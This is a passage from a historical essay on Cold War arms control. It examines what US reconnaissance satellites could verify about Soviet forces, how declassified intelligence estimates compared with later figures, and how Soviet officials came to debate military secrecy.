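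The satellites could do this only if the Soviet Union did not interfere with them. In October 1970, during the negotiations, it tested anti-satellite weapons, and NATO governments worried that the agreement might not protect American satellites. The ABM Treaty did protect them through a rule against interference, which Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* explains as a ban on destroying or degrading the sensors, or otherwise stopping them from collecting what verification required.

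The treaty also banned deliberate concealment that would impede verification, though neither side had to change its existing methods of construction and assembly. The Soviet Union accepted that the Americans would look, but it could go on building submarines under a roof.

The US officials who ran the satellites were less confident in them than those negotiating the treaties were. One official at the National Reconnaissance Office wrote that the office's representative needed to "temper the optimism" about what the satellites could do. The office estimated that, in the worst case, monitoring an agreement would take six Hexagon and six Gambit launches a year instead of four of each. The extra Hexagons would search built-up areas for mobile anti-missile weapons. The Nixon administration had cancelled Hexagon in 1969 to save money, but reversed the decision partly because the CIA pointed out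 that the American proposals for SALT assumed that Hexagon's photographs would be available.

Years of photographs did not end the argument over whether the Soviet SA-5 missile was, or could become, a defense against ballistic missiles. Its sites had at first looked as though they might be meant for that purpose. By the late 1960s intelligence analysts had concluded that the SA-5 was an anti-aircraft weapon, but some American military officials insisted that the Soviets could upgrade it. In June 1970, a Soviet official at the talks told the Americans that an upgrade would mean replacing virtually every component. Sayre Stevens, a CIA official who was there, thought this admission largely settled the matter. It carried weight because it agreed with what the CIA already believed, but it reduced a fear that the photographs had not.

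### What photographs could not settle

An accurate count of silos did not show how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Gas pushed many Soviet missiles out of their silos before the engines lit, a method called "cold launch" that left the silos reusable. Shearer noted that the agreements did not limit production or stop either side from keeping old missiles, so the Soviet Union could legally store spare missiles and reload.

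Warheads were even harder to count. During SALT I, American officials considered a ban on testing missiles that release several warheads at different targets. The National Reconnaissance Office could not find a definition that would cover such missiles without also covering its own satellites, which released several film capsules. SALT II eventually used a counting rule under which neither side could put more warheads on a type of missile than it had tested by 1 May 1979. The Soviet SS-18 therefore counted as having ten, although it could have carried many more. That number came from watching test flights and could not be confirmed by photographing a closed silo.

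Satellites could show that a missile factory was busy, but not how many missiles it made. This is why the INF Treaty put American inspectors permanently at the gates of the Votkinsk plant.

A building's purpose could also remain in dispute after satellites had photographed it clearly. In 1983 the United States discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and denied for years that it had broken the treaty. Tsypkin records that the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in 1989.

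Laboratory work was almost invisible from above, and the Soviet Union developed biological weapons in institutes that looked like civilian ones from outside. Seismic monitoring had gaps too. Shearer blamed the lack of a complete ban on nuclear tests largely on the difficulty of distinguishing a small underground explosion from an earthquake.

Satellites also could not photograph war plans. Under Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet Union declared that it did not believe anyone could win a nuclear war and was not seeking military superiority. According to Tsypkin, civilian officials later acknowledged that this declaration had not affected the real plans, which were still to fight and win such a war. Missiles and bases would have looked the same in photographs whether the declaration was sincere or not.

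CNN (2016) reported that Hexagon's photographs let analysts conclusively count Soviet troops, tanks and aircraft. The claim is more convincing for tanks than for troops. Soviet figures for the forces in East Germany left out civilian employees on the grounds that they had no military training, but Tsypkin found that all of them, including women, were required to train. Even a perfect count from orbit could not have settled whether these employees were soldiers, or shown the poor technical skills, low morale and bullying of conscripts that the Soviet press began to describe under glasnost.

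### How the Soviet Union adapted

The Soviet Union kept hiding things after it accepted the satellites. In August 1972, three months after the signing of SALT I, Major General Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office noted that the Soviets were increasingly using techniques to avoid detection by satellite. He worried about an anti-missile weapon disguised as an anti-aircraft one. It would be very hard to identify in photographs, and the Soviets could test it without telemetry, since anti-aircraft missiles in service often flew without it anyway. During the treaty negotiations, the United States had announced which kinds of test it would treat as evidence of a violation, such as firing an anti-aircraft missile when a warhead was coming down. Allen pointed out that the United States now had to be able to detect such tests.

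Hexagon carried small amounts of colour and infrared film, partly to detect camouflage, an older method of concealment. Living plants reflect infrared light strongly but many green paints do not, so a painted net that blends into a forest in an ordinary photograph may stand out in an infrared one.

Mobile missiles were harder to count than silos, which stay in one place. Two photographs taken a week apart may show the same launcher in two places, or miss it both times. The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 on road vehicles in the late 1970s, followed in 1985 by the SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile. It also encrypted more of its telemetry. SALT II banned encryption that impeded verification, and in January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union was breaking this rule.

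All this took money and effort, which suggests that Soviet commanders still valued secrecy highly, though the secrets they were protecting had changed somewhat. Satellites can find the garrison of a mobile missile, and commanders may not mind if an enemy knows roughly how many missiles they have. They move the missile to hide its current location. Keeping that location secret became more valuable as the Americans learned the position of every silo.

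Soviet commanders also had to consider how the satellites would be used in a war. The Elliott School of International Affairs' *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024) summarises research by the historian Aaron Bateman, who found that the Pentagon treated reconnaissance satellites as part of its effort to gain a military advantage through advanced technology. Historians had usually described them as stabilising. A satellite that delivers pictures in minutes can help aim weapons at moving forces, so the Soviet military still had reason to hide from it despite the treaties.

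### General Losev's maps

In July 1989 the Soviet general A. I. Losev argued against releasing maps at a scale of 1:100,000 or larger. He said that a foreign power would find them too difficult and expensive to recreate, and that satellite photographs could not establish an object's exact location without them. If he was right about the photographs, premise 1 would be much weaker, because a photograph of a silo is of limited use for targeting without the silo's exact location.

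The first American mapping satellites, called Argon, flew in the early 1960s. They had a resolution of about 140 metres, and only 7 of 12 missions succeeded, according to a National Reconnaissance Office fact sheet. Between 1973 and 1980, twelve Hexagon satellites carried a special mapping camera. *HEXAGON (KH-9) Mapping Camera Program and Evolution* (Burnett, 1982) describes the camera in detail.

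The camera photographed the ground and the stars together. Analysts used the stars to work out exactly which way the satellite was pointing, and tracking data to work out where it was in its orbit. They could then calculate the position of anything in the picture without a Soviet map. In 1973, 90 per cent of the positions they calculated in Europe and Asia were accurate to within 43 metres horizontally. By 1979 the figure was 21 metres, or about a fifth of a millimetre on a 1:100,000 map. The most accurate American intercontinental missile of the 1980s was expected to miss its target by more than 21 metres.

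Burnett records that the programme fixed the positions of more than 70,000 targets. It also helped produce maps at 1:50,000, twice the scale that Losev was trying to protect, and over 1,000 sets of terrain data for cruise missiles, which navigate by comparing the ground below with a stored profile.

Losev was therefore wrong about location, at least for the United States. His point about expense was stronger, since few other countries could have paid for twelve such satellites. He may not have known how far the Americans had got, because Burnett's top-secret history stayed classified until 2012.

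Kokeyev and Androsov had justified the Soviet refusal of Open Skies by saying that aerial photographs would have helped the United States to aim its weapons. By the late 1970s American satellites could take the photographs needed for this, so refusing visits to fixed bases no longer protected them from being targeted.

### What Moscow knew about the satellites

A government can conclude that a secret has lost its value only if it realises that a rival has discovered the secret. Washington made this difficult by keeping its satellites' abilities vague, even while it negotiated treaties that depended on them. It did so because a rival who knew the satellites' limits could hide things more easily.

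The National Reconnaissance Office was secret for about thirty years, and most members of Congress did not know it existed, according to its *NRO History in Photos* (2024). In 1969 the head of NASA proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite for checking arms agreements, but the government did not adopt the idea. The phrase "national technical means" let both sides refer to spy satellites in a treaty without admitting they had any. President Carter officially acknowledged American reconnaissance satellites only in October 1978. The public learned the story of Corona in 1995, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* recounts.

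Moscow had other ways to learn about American satellites. It had been flying its own photographic satellites since 1962, so its experts understood in general what a camera in orbit could do. In the mid-1970s Christopher Boyce, who worked for the company that built the Rhyolite satellites, passed documents about American satellites to the Soviet Union through a friend. In 1978 William Kampiles, a former junior CIA employee, sold a technical manual for the KH-11 satellite to a Soviet officer in Athens for $3,000.

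By most accounts, Soviet experts did not at first realise that the KH-11 took photographs, because it never dropped any film, and Soviet forces did not always hide from it. If so, the Soviets underestimated American satellites for more than a year after the KH-11 was launched, and learned what it could do only because someone sold them the manual.

The Americans also revealed a good deal. During the SALT talks they presented their own figures for Soviet forces, while the Soviet delegation offered none. In an often-repeated story, General Nikolai Ogarkov asked an American delegate not to discuss such details in front of the Soviet civilians, who were not supposed to know them. From 1981 the Pentagon published what it was willing to reveal in a series of illustrated booklets called *Soviet Military Power*. In 1984 *Jane's Defence Weekly* printed three KH-11 photographs, leaked by an American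 naval analyst, of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction in a Black Sea shipyard. In the spring of 1986, a few months before the Stockholm agreement, television viewers around the world saw civilian satellite pictures of the damaged nuclear reactor at Chernobyl.

By 1985, the Soviet General Staff had every opportunity to learn that the United States could count the Soviet Union's large weapons and photograph its bases in detail. It could not have known exactly how good the photographs were or which ones American analysts had misread. The Ogarkov story suggests that Soviet civilians might know much less about their country's forces than their generals did, and less than the Americans did.

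### Which secrets had lost their value by 1985

It was no longer worth hiding the location of fixed Soviet bases or the number of silos, missile submarines and heavy bombers from the United States, because the American counts were accurate and Soviet officials had seen them. Secrecy still had some effect on people without spy satellites, including Soviet citizens and most foreign governments, but it was the United States that had thousands of warheads aimed at the Soviet Union.

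Secrets about mobile missiles and ground forces had lost only part of their value. Satellites could find garrisons, tank parks and training grounds, but they could not follow every launcher, and a KH-11 could not see troops through cloud. The Soviet Union still had many secrets worth protecting in its stores, factories, laboratories and war plans. The condition of its troops also remained largely hidden, and may have been the secret its generals most wanted to keep.

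Premise 1 is therefore strongest for weapons that the 1986 Stockholm agreement and the 1987 INF Treaty did not cover. Neither agreement sent inspectors to count silos or submarines. At Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed to let foreigners observe its troops, whose quality and intentions analysts judged poorly from satellite images. Under the INF Treaty, it accepted inspectors at its mobile missile bases and at the gates of a factory.

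Tsypkin thought that the former missile bases would reveal little that satellites had not already shown, and that anything new would hardly matter because the missiles were going to be scrapped. He suggested that Soviet officials had more reason to worry about contact between their soldiers and the Americans, and about a factory that could no longer change its work without foreigners noticing. Satellites had made opening the bases easier to accept, but had done very little to make those other concessions easier.

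## Whether secrecy inflated Western estimates

Historians can test premise 2, that Western analysts overestimated what stayed hidden, because the United States has declassified many of its Cold War forecasts. The most important were the National Intelligence Estimates, in which the CIA, the State Department and the intelligence branches of the armed forces gave a common view of the Soviet Union and recorded their disagreements. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff, who had worked on some of the estimates, compares many of them with the figures that emerged later. The CIA also reviewed its own record in classified studies dated February 1976 and April 1989.

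| Subject | Date of estimate | Estimate | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs ready for use | August 1950 | 25 | None | Garthoff |
| Heavy bombers | 1955–57 | 700 to 800 by about 1960 | At most 150, plus 50 tankers | Garthoff |
| Medium jet bombers | 1954–57 | About 700 by 1958 | More than 1,400 by 1960 | Garthoff |
| Intercontinental missiles | December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 | Garthoff |
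| Men in the armed forces | December 1958 | 4.3 million | 3.6 million | Garthoff |
| Launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles | February 1960 | 250 by mid-1961, then steady | 709 in 1964 | Garthoff |
| Intercontinental missiles | October 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 | Garthoff |
| Intercontinental missiles | October 1965 | 500 to 1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 | Garthoff |
| Backfire bombers | 1976 (Team B) | 500 by 1984 | 235 | Garthoff |
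| Share of long-range missiles and bombers replaced, 1975–85 | 1975 | Over 90 per cent | Under 60 per cent | CIA |
| Growth of defence spending from 1976 | Late 1970s | 4 to 5 per cent a year | About 2 per cent a year | Garthoff |

These are the conspicuous failures, and many other forecasts were about right. The errors went in both directions. Until 1961 American analysts expected too many weapons that could reach the United States and too few that could reach only Europe and Asia. For the rest of the 1960s they expected too few intercontinental missiles, and from the mid-1970s their forecasts were too high again. The Soviet Union was very secretive throughout, so secrecy cannot explain why the errors changed direction. Secrecy made large errors possible, but the analysts' assumptions determined whether forecasts were too high or too low.

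### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s the United States had little information about Soviet aircraft factories. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes the 1955 American forecast of nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers to "mirror-imaging". Analysts assumed that the Soviet Union, which had little experience of long-range bombing, would want the same kind of fleet as the United States. They made a similar assumption about tankers, which refuel bombers in flight. In 1954 they expected the Soviet air force, which had no experience of aerial refuelling, to have 850 tankers by 1959. It never had more than about 70. The CIA studied the aircraft factories in U-2 photographs, and by 1958 it had given up the high forecasts.

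Public Soviet successes, rather than secrecy, explain why American fears of a missile gap arose when they did. Between October 1954 and March 1957, American analysts estimated that the first Soviet intercontinental missiles would enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. The Soviet Union then tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Within months, analysts had brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959 and were forecasting as many as 500 missiles by mid-1961. The Soviet Union was no more secretive at the end of 1957 than it had been in March.

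Khrushchev deliberately increased Western alarm by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The CIA's 1989 review found that analysts took him seriously because they had no photographs to check his claims against. Because secrecy kept his bluff from being exposed, the missile gap is a poor example of a state that suffered because others misinterpreted its silence.

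Soviet missile tests stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959, and the American agencies drew opposite conclusions. Air Force intelligence thought the Soviet Union had solved its technical problems and was already deploying the missile. The CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected it had not. Howard Stoertz, a CIA estimator, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* that by late 1959 he and his colleagues were convinced there was no crash programme. After that the agencies could no longer agree on an estimate. In June 1961 the Air Force was still forecasting up to 1,450 missiles by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union reached in 1971. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans and forecast Soviet intercontinental missiles better, but they did badly on medium-range ones.

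Corona's photographs settled the dispute. Bird writes in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain Resolving the Missile Gap with Technology* that estimates from September 1961 showed President Kennedy that the missile gap was a myth. Analysts then put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Even this was too high, since the Soviet Union had deployed only four of its bulky first missiles and was waiting for a better model.

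### When the estimates were too low

In February 1960, when the missile gap was at its height, American analysts thought the Soviet Union would want only 250 launchers for the missiles it aimed at Europe and Asia. They raised the estimate repeatedly as construction continued, to about 700 by 1963. Garthoff blames their assumptions more than their information. American nuclear bombers were stationed close to Soviet borders, but the analysts regarded Europe and Asia as "peripheral" and admitted in 1963 that they found it hard to understand why Moscow gave these missiles such priority.

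Analysts made another mistake in the mid-1960s, even with satellites. They counted the existing silos accurately but expected the Soviet Union to build far fewer new ones than it did. They assumed that Moscow wanted only to deter an attack, that a few hundred well-protected missiles would be enough, and that Soviet leaders would not try to match the American total. Garthoff finds the last assumption hard to understand, because the United States was itself deploying more than 1,000 missiles to deter an attack. The CIA's 1976 review concluded that the analysts had exaggerated the obstacles to the Soviet build-up and underestimated the political and military pressure to continue it.

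The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter drew public attention to these low forecasts in 1974. He compared the figures that defence secretaries gave Congress each year with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed, and found most of the forecasts were too low. He was attacking the idea that exaggerated American fears drove the arms race. His evidence is strong for the years he covered. But he began in the early 1960s, after the supposed missile gap had been disproved, so he left out the most notorious overestimates.

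Some underestimates came to light only after the Soviet Union broke up. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said the Soviet arsenal had peaked in 1986 at about 45,000 warheads, perhaps 12,000 more than Western analysts had generally believed. He put the stock of highly enriched uranium, which is used in bombs, at more than 1,200 tonnes, roughly twice the usual Western estimate. Russia had just agreed to sell the United States some of this uranium, so his ministry had a commercial reason to advertise a large stock, and nobody outside Russia had audited the stock. But if his figures are even roughly right, declaring all its warheads in 1986 would have made the Soviet Union look more dangerous.

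The low forecasts of the 1960s also hurt the Soviet Union later. When its missile build-up turned out to be much larger than expected, American analysts began to reconsider Soviet aims. According to Garthoff, this surprise led to the alarm of the 1970s and early 1980s about a Soviet first strike, which he calls the "second missile gap". The CIA's 1989 review found that analysts had based their forecasts on the rapid deployments of the late 1960s, although the Soviet Union never built at that rate again.

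### Team B and the high forecasts of 1974–86

In 1976 critics of détente on a presidential advisory board persuaded George Bush, then director of the CIA, to let an outside panel write a rival estimate. The panel, known as Team B, had access to the same secret material as the official analysts, so its disagreements with them were about interpretation.

Team B forecast that the Soviet Union would have more than twice as many Backfire bombers in 1984 as it actually had. It also overestimated the plane's range, which mattered because the two governments were arguing over whether the Backfire could attack the United States. It worried that Moscow would convert SS-20s into intercontinental missiles and criticised the official analysts for expecting the SS-16 programme to stay small. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union converted no SS-20s and deployed no SS-16s.

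Team B also considered whether the Soviet Union was developing ways to detect submarines without using sound. American intelligence had found no sign of this, and the panel treated the lack of evidence as ominous. Greater openness would have done little to reassure analysts who reasoned this way, because they could attribute an inspection that found nothing to Soviet concealment.

Team B had a stronger case about Soviet war plans. It argued that Moscow was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Soviet civilian officials later admitted this and, according to Tsypkin, also acknowledged that the Soviet Union had sought military superiority over NATO, Japan and China combined. Garthoff, a severe critic of Team B, has seen no evidence that Soviet leaders ever believed they could win. Both may be right, since a general staff can plan to win a war that its government does not expect to survive.

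Garthoff thinks Team B had little direct effect on the official estimates, but those estimates erred in the same direction. According to the CIA's 1989 review, every annual estimate published from 1974 to 1986 exaggerated how quickly the Soviet Union would replace its old missiles and bombers, even in projections that assumed a low level of effort. Of 17 weapons that analysts expected to enter service after 1970, ten arrived late, six on time and one early. The analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet military wanted. Moscow also delayed some weapons to comply with arms agreements, and others had serious technical problems.

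The forecasts were still too high when Gorbachev took office. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, the national estimate for 1984–85, predicted that new systems would replace nearly all Soviet intercontinental forces by the mid-1990s. By early 1989 only about a tenth of the land-based missiles were new. Premise 2 therefore fits the decade before 1986 better than the Cold War as a whole.

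Analysts did best where the two governments had agreed on limits. Once the SALT talks had begun to fix the number of missile launchers, American forecasts of that number were accurate through the 1970s. But from 1978 to 1985, even the lowest forecasts of warheads on Soviet intercontinental weapons exceeded the number actually deployed, partly because the United States had not ratified SALT II and analysts no longer assumed that its limits would hold. This supports a narrower version of premise 2, that uncertainty about what the Soviet Union would build next tended to inflate the forecasts of the 1980s and that an agreement could reduce that uncertainty.

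### What happened when Moscow disclosed something

A declaration could correct an overestimate even without inspectors to verify it. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by a third, from 3,624,000 men. The American estimate was about 700,000 higher. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, ordered a new study, in which the agency pressed the American services to justify their figures for their Soviet counterparts, and in many cases they could not. By May all the agencies had agreed that Khrushchev's number was "substantially correct". They also learned that most Soviet divisions were much further below full strength than they had thought.

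Khrushchev's figure was useful because the Americans had enough evidence to test it instead of simply taking his word for it. But more openness would have made the Soviet army look larger in some years. In 1952–53 the Soviet Union had nearly 6 million men under arms, while American estimates in the early and mid-1950s stayed between 4 and 4.5 million.

The INF Treaty provides the clearest test, because Moscow had to declare both the missiles that satellites could count and those they could not. The Soviet Union listed 405 deployed SS-20s and 245 non-deployed ones in the data attached to the treaty. The public American count of deployed launchers had been 441. Some of the difference probably reflects bases that the Soviet Union had recently closed or converted. Even if none of it does, the American figure for the deployed force was less than 10 percent too high.

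American agencies disagreed much more about the stored missiles. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, believed there were more of them than the CIA did. When the Senate debated the treaty in 1988, opponents led by Senator Jesse Helms cited the DIA's higher figure as evidence that Moscow was hiding missiles. The declaration alone did not end the dispute, since anyone who trusted the DIA could conclude that the declaration was false.

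The inspectors could not fully confirm the Soviet declaration of SS-20s, because the treaty allowed them to visit only declared sites. But no hidden SS-20s have come to light since, even after the Soviet Union broke up, so the declaration was probably accurate and the DIA's estimate too high. As in the earlier example of launchers and stored missiles, Moscow's figures differed little from Western estimates except where satellites could not count the weapons.

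In one case, secrecy led the Americans to count too few missiles. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23s, a shorter-range missile that the INF Treaty banned the superpowers from keeping. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them too. The Soviet Union had supplied the missiles before the treaty and had not mentioned them during the negotiations, and Washington accused it of bad faith.

A single visit to Sary Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan, undermined a worst-case estimate. During the 1980s the Pentagon's *Soviet Military Power* described lasers there as a threat to American satellites. In July 1989 Moscow admitted a group of American congressmen, scientists and journalists, who found a dated laser much too weak to pose that threat. Satellites had photographed the buildings for years, but the photographs could not show how powerful the laser was.

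Tsypkin observes that Americans who visited Soviet laser sites mainly saw equipment whose general characteristics American intelligence had already made public. The visit thus corrected an exaggeration and appears to have revealed little new information, as would be expected if the argument about satellites also applies to inspectors. But the visitors saw only what their hosts showed them and could not rule out a stronger laser somewhere else. Even this limited access annoyed many Soviet officers.

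A published budget figure is less useful when nobody can check how the government calculated it. Western estimates of the 1980 Soviet defence budget ranged from 48.7 billion to 107 billion rubles, according to the Hoover Institution. The official figure that Moscow published in 1989 led to a new argument about what it left out.

### Whether the estimates drove Western arms programmes

According to Premise 3, overestimates hurt the Soviet Union by feeding Western arms programmes. Garthoff describes an attitude among American estimators that made this likely. They thought an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would merely cause the United States to buy more insurance than it needed. They hardly considered that the Soviet Union might see the insurance as a threat and build more weapons of its own.

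NSC 68, the policy paper of April 1950 that made the case for American rearmament, used an inflated CIA estimate that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, and treated that year as especially dangerous. The paper was written to support a build-up, and it ignored the CIA's judgment in the same estimate that 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Moscow to attack. A few years later, the bomber gap created pressure to speed up production of the B-52, the American heavy bomber.

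The best evidence for premise 3 comes from the missile build-up of the early 1960s. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and as president he expanded the land-based Minuteman and submarine-based Polaris missile programmes. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained the decision in a speech of September 1967, which the history blog Weapons and Warfare summarises. McNamara said that the Soviet Union had few intercontinental missiles in 1961 but had the industry to build many more. Washington did not know whether the Soviets would do so, so it built up its own arsenal as insurance. McNamara added that the United States would have needed a smaller arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

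McNamara had made the decision himself, so his account deserves weight. But he was also defending that decision, and uncertainty about the enemy was a more respectable reason than pressure from Congress. Even if he was right, the information he lacked was about Soviet plans, which an inspector at a missile base could not have supplied.

The American build-up seems to have left the Soviet Union worse off. The United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers from 1963 to 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 over the next five years. The sequence is consistent with a Soviet reaction, although Moscow may have wanted a large force anyway.

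American officials also cited Soviet missile defences when they decided to put several warheads on each missile. In the late 1960s the national estimates allowed for up to 7,000 Soviet launchers for defensive missiles. Moscow agreed to a limit of 100 in the ABM Treaty and its 1974 protocol. If fear of Soviet defences had been the main reason for the extra warheads, the United States could then have stopped adding them. It kept adding them, and by 1980 it had 9,200 warheads on intercontinental weapons, against 6,000 for the Soviet Union.

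Other programmes also outlasted the estimates that had justified them. The missile gap was over by September 1961, before the Kennedy administration settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Desmond Ball's history *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) attributes that number largely to bargaining among the White House, McNamara, the armed services and Congress. In an often-told story, McNamara admitted to White House advisers that a smaller force might be enough, but said Congress would not accept fewer than about 950.

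Low estimates did not lead the United States to limit its own forces either. It deployed more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles in the mid-1960s, when its analysts expected the Soviet Union to have only 400 to 700 by the end of the decade. It had ordered many of these missiles several years earlier, which partly explains the buildup. But it then stopped adding launchers in 1967, just as the Soviet total was rising quickly, because adding warheads increased its striking power more effectively.

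The M-X, an American missile with ten warheads, had a similar history. Its supporters argued that accurate Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy the Minuteman force in its silos. The estimates of 1977 to 1980 had exaggerated Soviet accuracy, and by 1985 analysts were predicting the danger about ten years later than before. The Air Force deployed the M-X from 1986 anyway, in old Minuteman silos that were no safer than before. The CIA had judged in April 1981 that the Soviet Union feared the M-X as a threat to its land-based missiles, which carried nearly three-quarters of its intercontinental warheads.

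The Reagan administration handled a correction to the spending estimates in much the same way. In 1982 CIA analysts found that Soviet defence spending had been growing at only about 2 per cent a year since 1976, and that spending on weapons had hardly grown. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, stopped mentioning the subject, and American defence budgets continued to rise until the middle of the decade.

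The desire for weapons may have produced some of the estimates. During the missile gap, the highest figures came from the Air Force, which wanted more missiles, while the Army and the Navy gave much lower ones. Matthias (2001), a former member of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, believes that civilian analysts were consistently right and military analysts wrong in a four-decade dispute over Soviet intentions. He was on the civilian side himself, and the CIA shared responsibility for the low missile forecasts of the 1960s. But Garthoff also finds that the CIA had less institutional interest in the answer than the services did.

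NATO decided in 1979 to answer the SS-20 with new American missiles in Europe, which were deployed in the 1980s. Here too, the American count of deployed SS-20s was fairly accurate. A more exact count would not have changed Western governments' minds. Garthoff argues that they misunderstood the SS-20's purpose because they did not appreciate why Moscow wanted to replace its older missiles facing Europe.

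Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that inflated estimates caused the American build-up. They more likely affected its speed and size and helped its supporters win arguments in Congress. Anyone who wanted fewer missiles had trouble proving that the Soviet threat was smaller than the Air Force claimed.

### Errors that openness would not have cured

Some of the worst overestimates arose because the CIA lacked data, and they were corrected when it got better data. Photographs showed what the bomber factories were producing and where the first missiles stood. Soviet disclosure helped the CIA determine how many men were in each division and, for later estimates, how many SS-20s were in storage and how powerful the laser at Sary Shagan was.

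Even complete access to Soviet bases would not have prevented other errors, because the forecasts concerned weapons that did not yet exist. A tour of every Soviet missile silo in 1965 would not have shown an American visitor how many the government would build by 1975. Publishing the Soviet plans might have helped, but even genuine plans can go wrong. In 1972 American analysts expected a new Soviet heavy bomber in 1978, but it did not appear until 1988, and then in very small numbers.

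American analysts also had good evidence of Soviet economic weakness, but it did little to lower the military forecasts. MacEachin's *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* cites dozens of CIA reports on the declining Soviet economy from the mid-1970s onwards, many of them public from the start. In 1976 Team B denied that civilian economic needs were restraining Soviet nuclear forces at all, but according to Garthoff, Moscow had just slowed the growth of its military spending.

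In 1986 the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis, which MacEachin ran from 1984 to 1989, tried to record a dissent from the national forecast of Soviet nuclear forces. It argued that Gorbachev could not both pay for the predicted weapons and revive the economy. The agency's own 1989 review found that the 1986 forecast, like its predecessors, was too high, and that analysts had given little weight to economic difficulty. MacEachin wrote to defend the CIA against the charge that it had missed the Soviet decline, so he had an interest in emphasising what his office got right. Some of the accusers were former officials who should have had access to the agency's reports, and he concluded that communication between the agency and policymakers had been poor at best.

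## Whether Soviet leaders believed the argument and acted on it

Premises 4 and 5 are about what Soviet leaders believed and why they acted, so evidence about satellites or Western estimates cannot settle them. Soviet officials debated military secrecy in print from 1988, so the views some of them held by then are fairly easy to find. But the leadership had privately decided in the summer of 1986 to accept inspectors, and historians know much less about its reasons at the time.

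### The public case for openness

In January 1988 *Kommunist*, the party's theoretical journal, published an article on national security by three civilian analysts, Vitaly Zhurkin, Sergei Karaganov and Andrei Kortunov. Tsypkin cites the article as arguing that there was practically no danger of a conventional invasion from the West. This argument weakened one of the oldest reasons for military secrecy. The German attack of 1941 had taught Soviet planners to hide their forces, but they had less need to do so if the West was unlikely to invade.

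In an article on secrecy in the same journal that September, Vladimir Rubanov complained that opponents of disarmament exploited the lack of information about Soviet forces. He argued that secrecy also held back the peace movement in the West and deprived Soviet diplomats and scholars of the facts they needed to answer their critics. He proposed a rule of "equal secrecy", under which the Soviet Union would be about as open as the major Western powers. He expected that if it were more open than they were, "moral advantages" and the support of foreign public opinion would compensate. He also thought that more openness in science would eventually produce better Soviet weapons.

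Rubanov weighed gains against losses, as premises 2 and 3 require, and thought that openness would bring more gains than losses. But nothing in Tsypkin's detailed summary of the article suggests that Rubanov relied on premise 1, that American satellites had already exposed most of what the Soviet Union was hiding. He also considered some secrecy legitimate as long as the world was divided between socialism and capitalism. His post at a KGB institute drew attention to the article, but he was not speaking for the KGB. Tsypkin reports that the KGB fired a scholar from its research institute after he called in print for the removal of many secrecy barriers, a description that fits Rubanov.

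Premise 1 appears as an administrative rule in an official study of secrecy that began at about the same time and finished by the end of 1989. The KGB, the foreign ministry, the state planners, the body that ran the defence industry and several institutes of the Academy of Sciences took part. They recommended that ministries estimate the economic loss from classifying information and declassify whatever they probably could not keep secret. Under the second rule, a state would stop guarding the location of a missile silo once foreign satellites had photographed it. The rule had no immediate effect because the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, had not yet passed a law on state secrets.

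The foreign ministry made the most complete public case. In autumn 1988 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the United Nations that the elimination of secrecy was "becoming a factor of security". He pointed out that the American defence secretary had recently sat at the controls of a secret Soviet bomber. His subordinates Kokeyev and Androsov quote the speech in their 1990 history and add that secrecy had brought the Soviet Union apparent military and political gains, but also distrust, isolation and an "image of the enemy". They also write that hiding most military information had often led to decisions based on the "worst version". They do not say whose decisions, but presumably they mean those of Western governments. If so, the passage amounts to premises 2 and 3.

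Kokeyev and Androsov also came close to premise 1. They thought new technology, including new means of verification, had made it "hardly possible" to preserve a closed society. The passage does not mention satellites and could equally refer to computers or broadcasting. They were writing for a United Nations institute four years after the decision, and they were defending their own ministry's policy. Their chapter is good evidence that Soviet diplomats used most of the argument by 1990, but weak evidence of why their government had acted in 1986.

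Senior officials also came to believe that Soviet arms policy had provoked a Western response, though they tended to blame the weapons rather than the secrecy around them. In a speech published in August 1988, Shevardnadze discussed the "second strategic front" that had opened against the Soviet Union in Europe. Soviet writers used this phrase for the American missiles, capable of threatening Soviet command centres and the leadership itself, that NATO had deployed in answer to the SS-20. Kokeyev and Androsov cited the decision to modernise the medium-range missiles and the invasion of Afghanistan as examples of what the new parliament should prevent in future. A government could learn from this that it had deployed too many missiles and still not conclude that it should let foreigners count them.

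### The military's answer

Soviet officers who opposed openness did not deny that satellites revealed a great deal. V. Doronin, who wrote the 1989 article on espionage in *Krasnaya Zvezda*, argued that satellites did not reveal enough, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency was using INF Treaty inspections, among other means, to fill the gaps. He also complained that Soviet scholars at international conferences were giving away information highly useful to a clever specialist.

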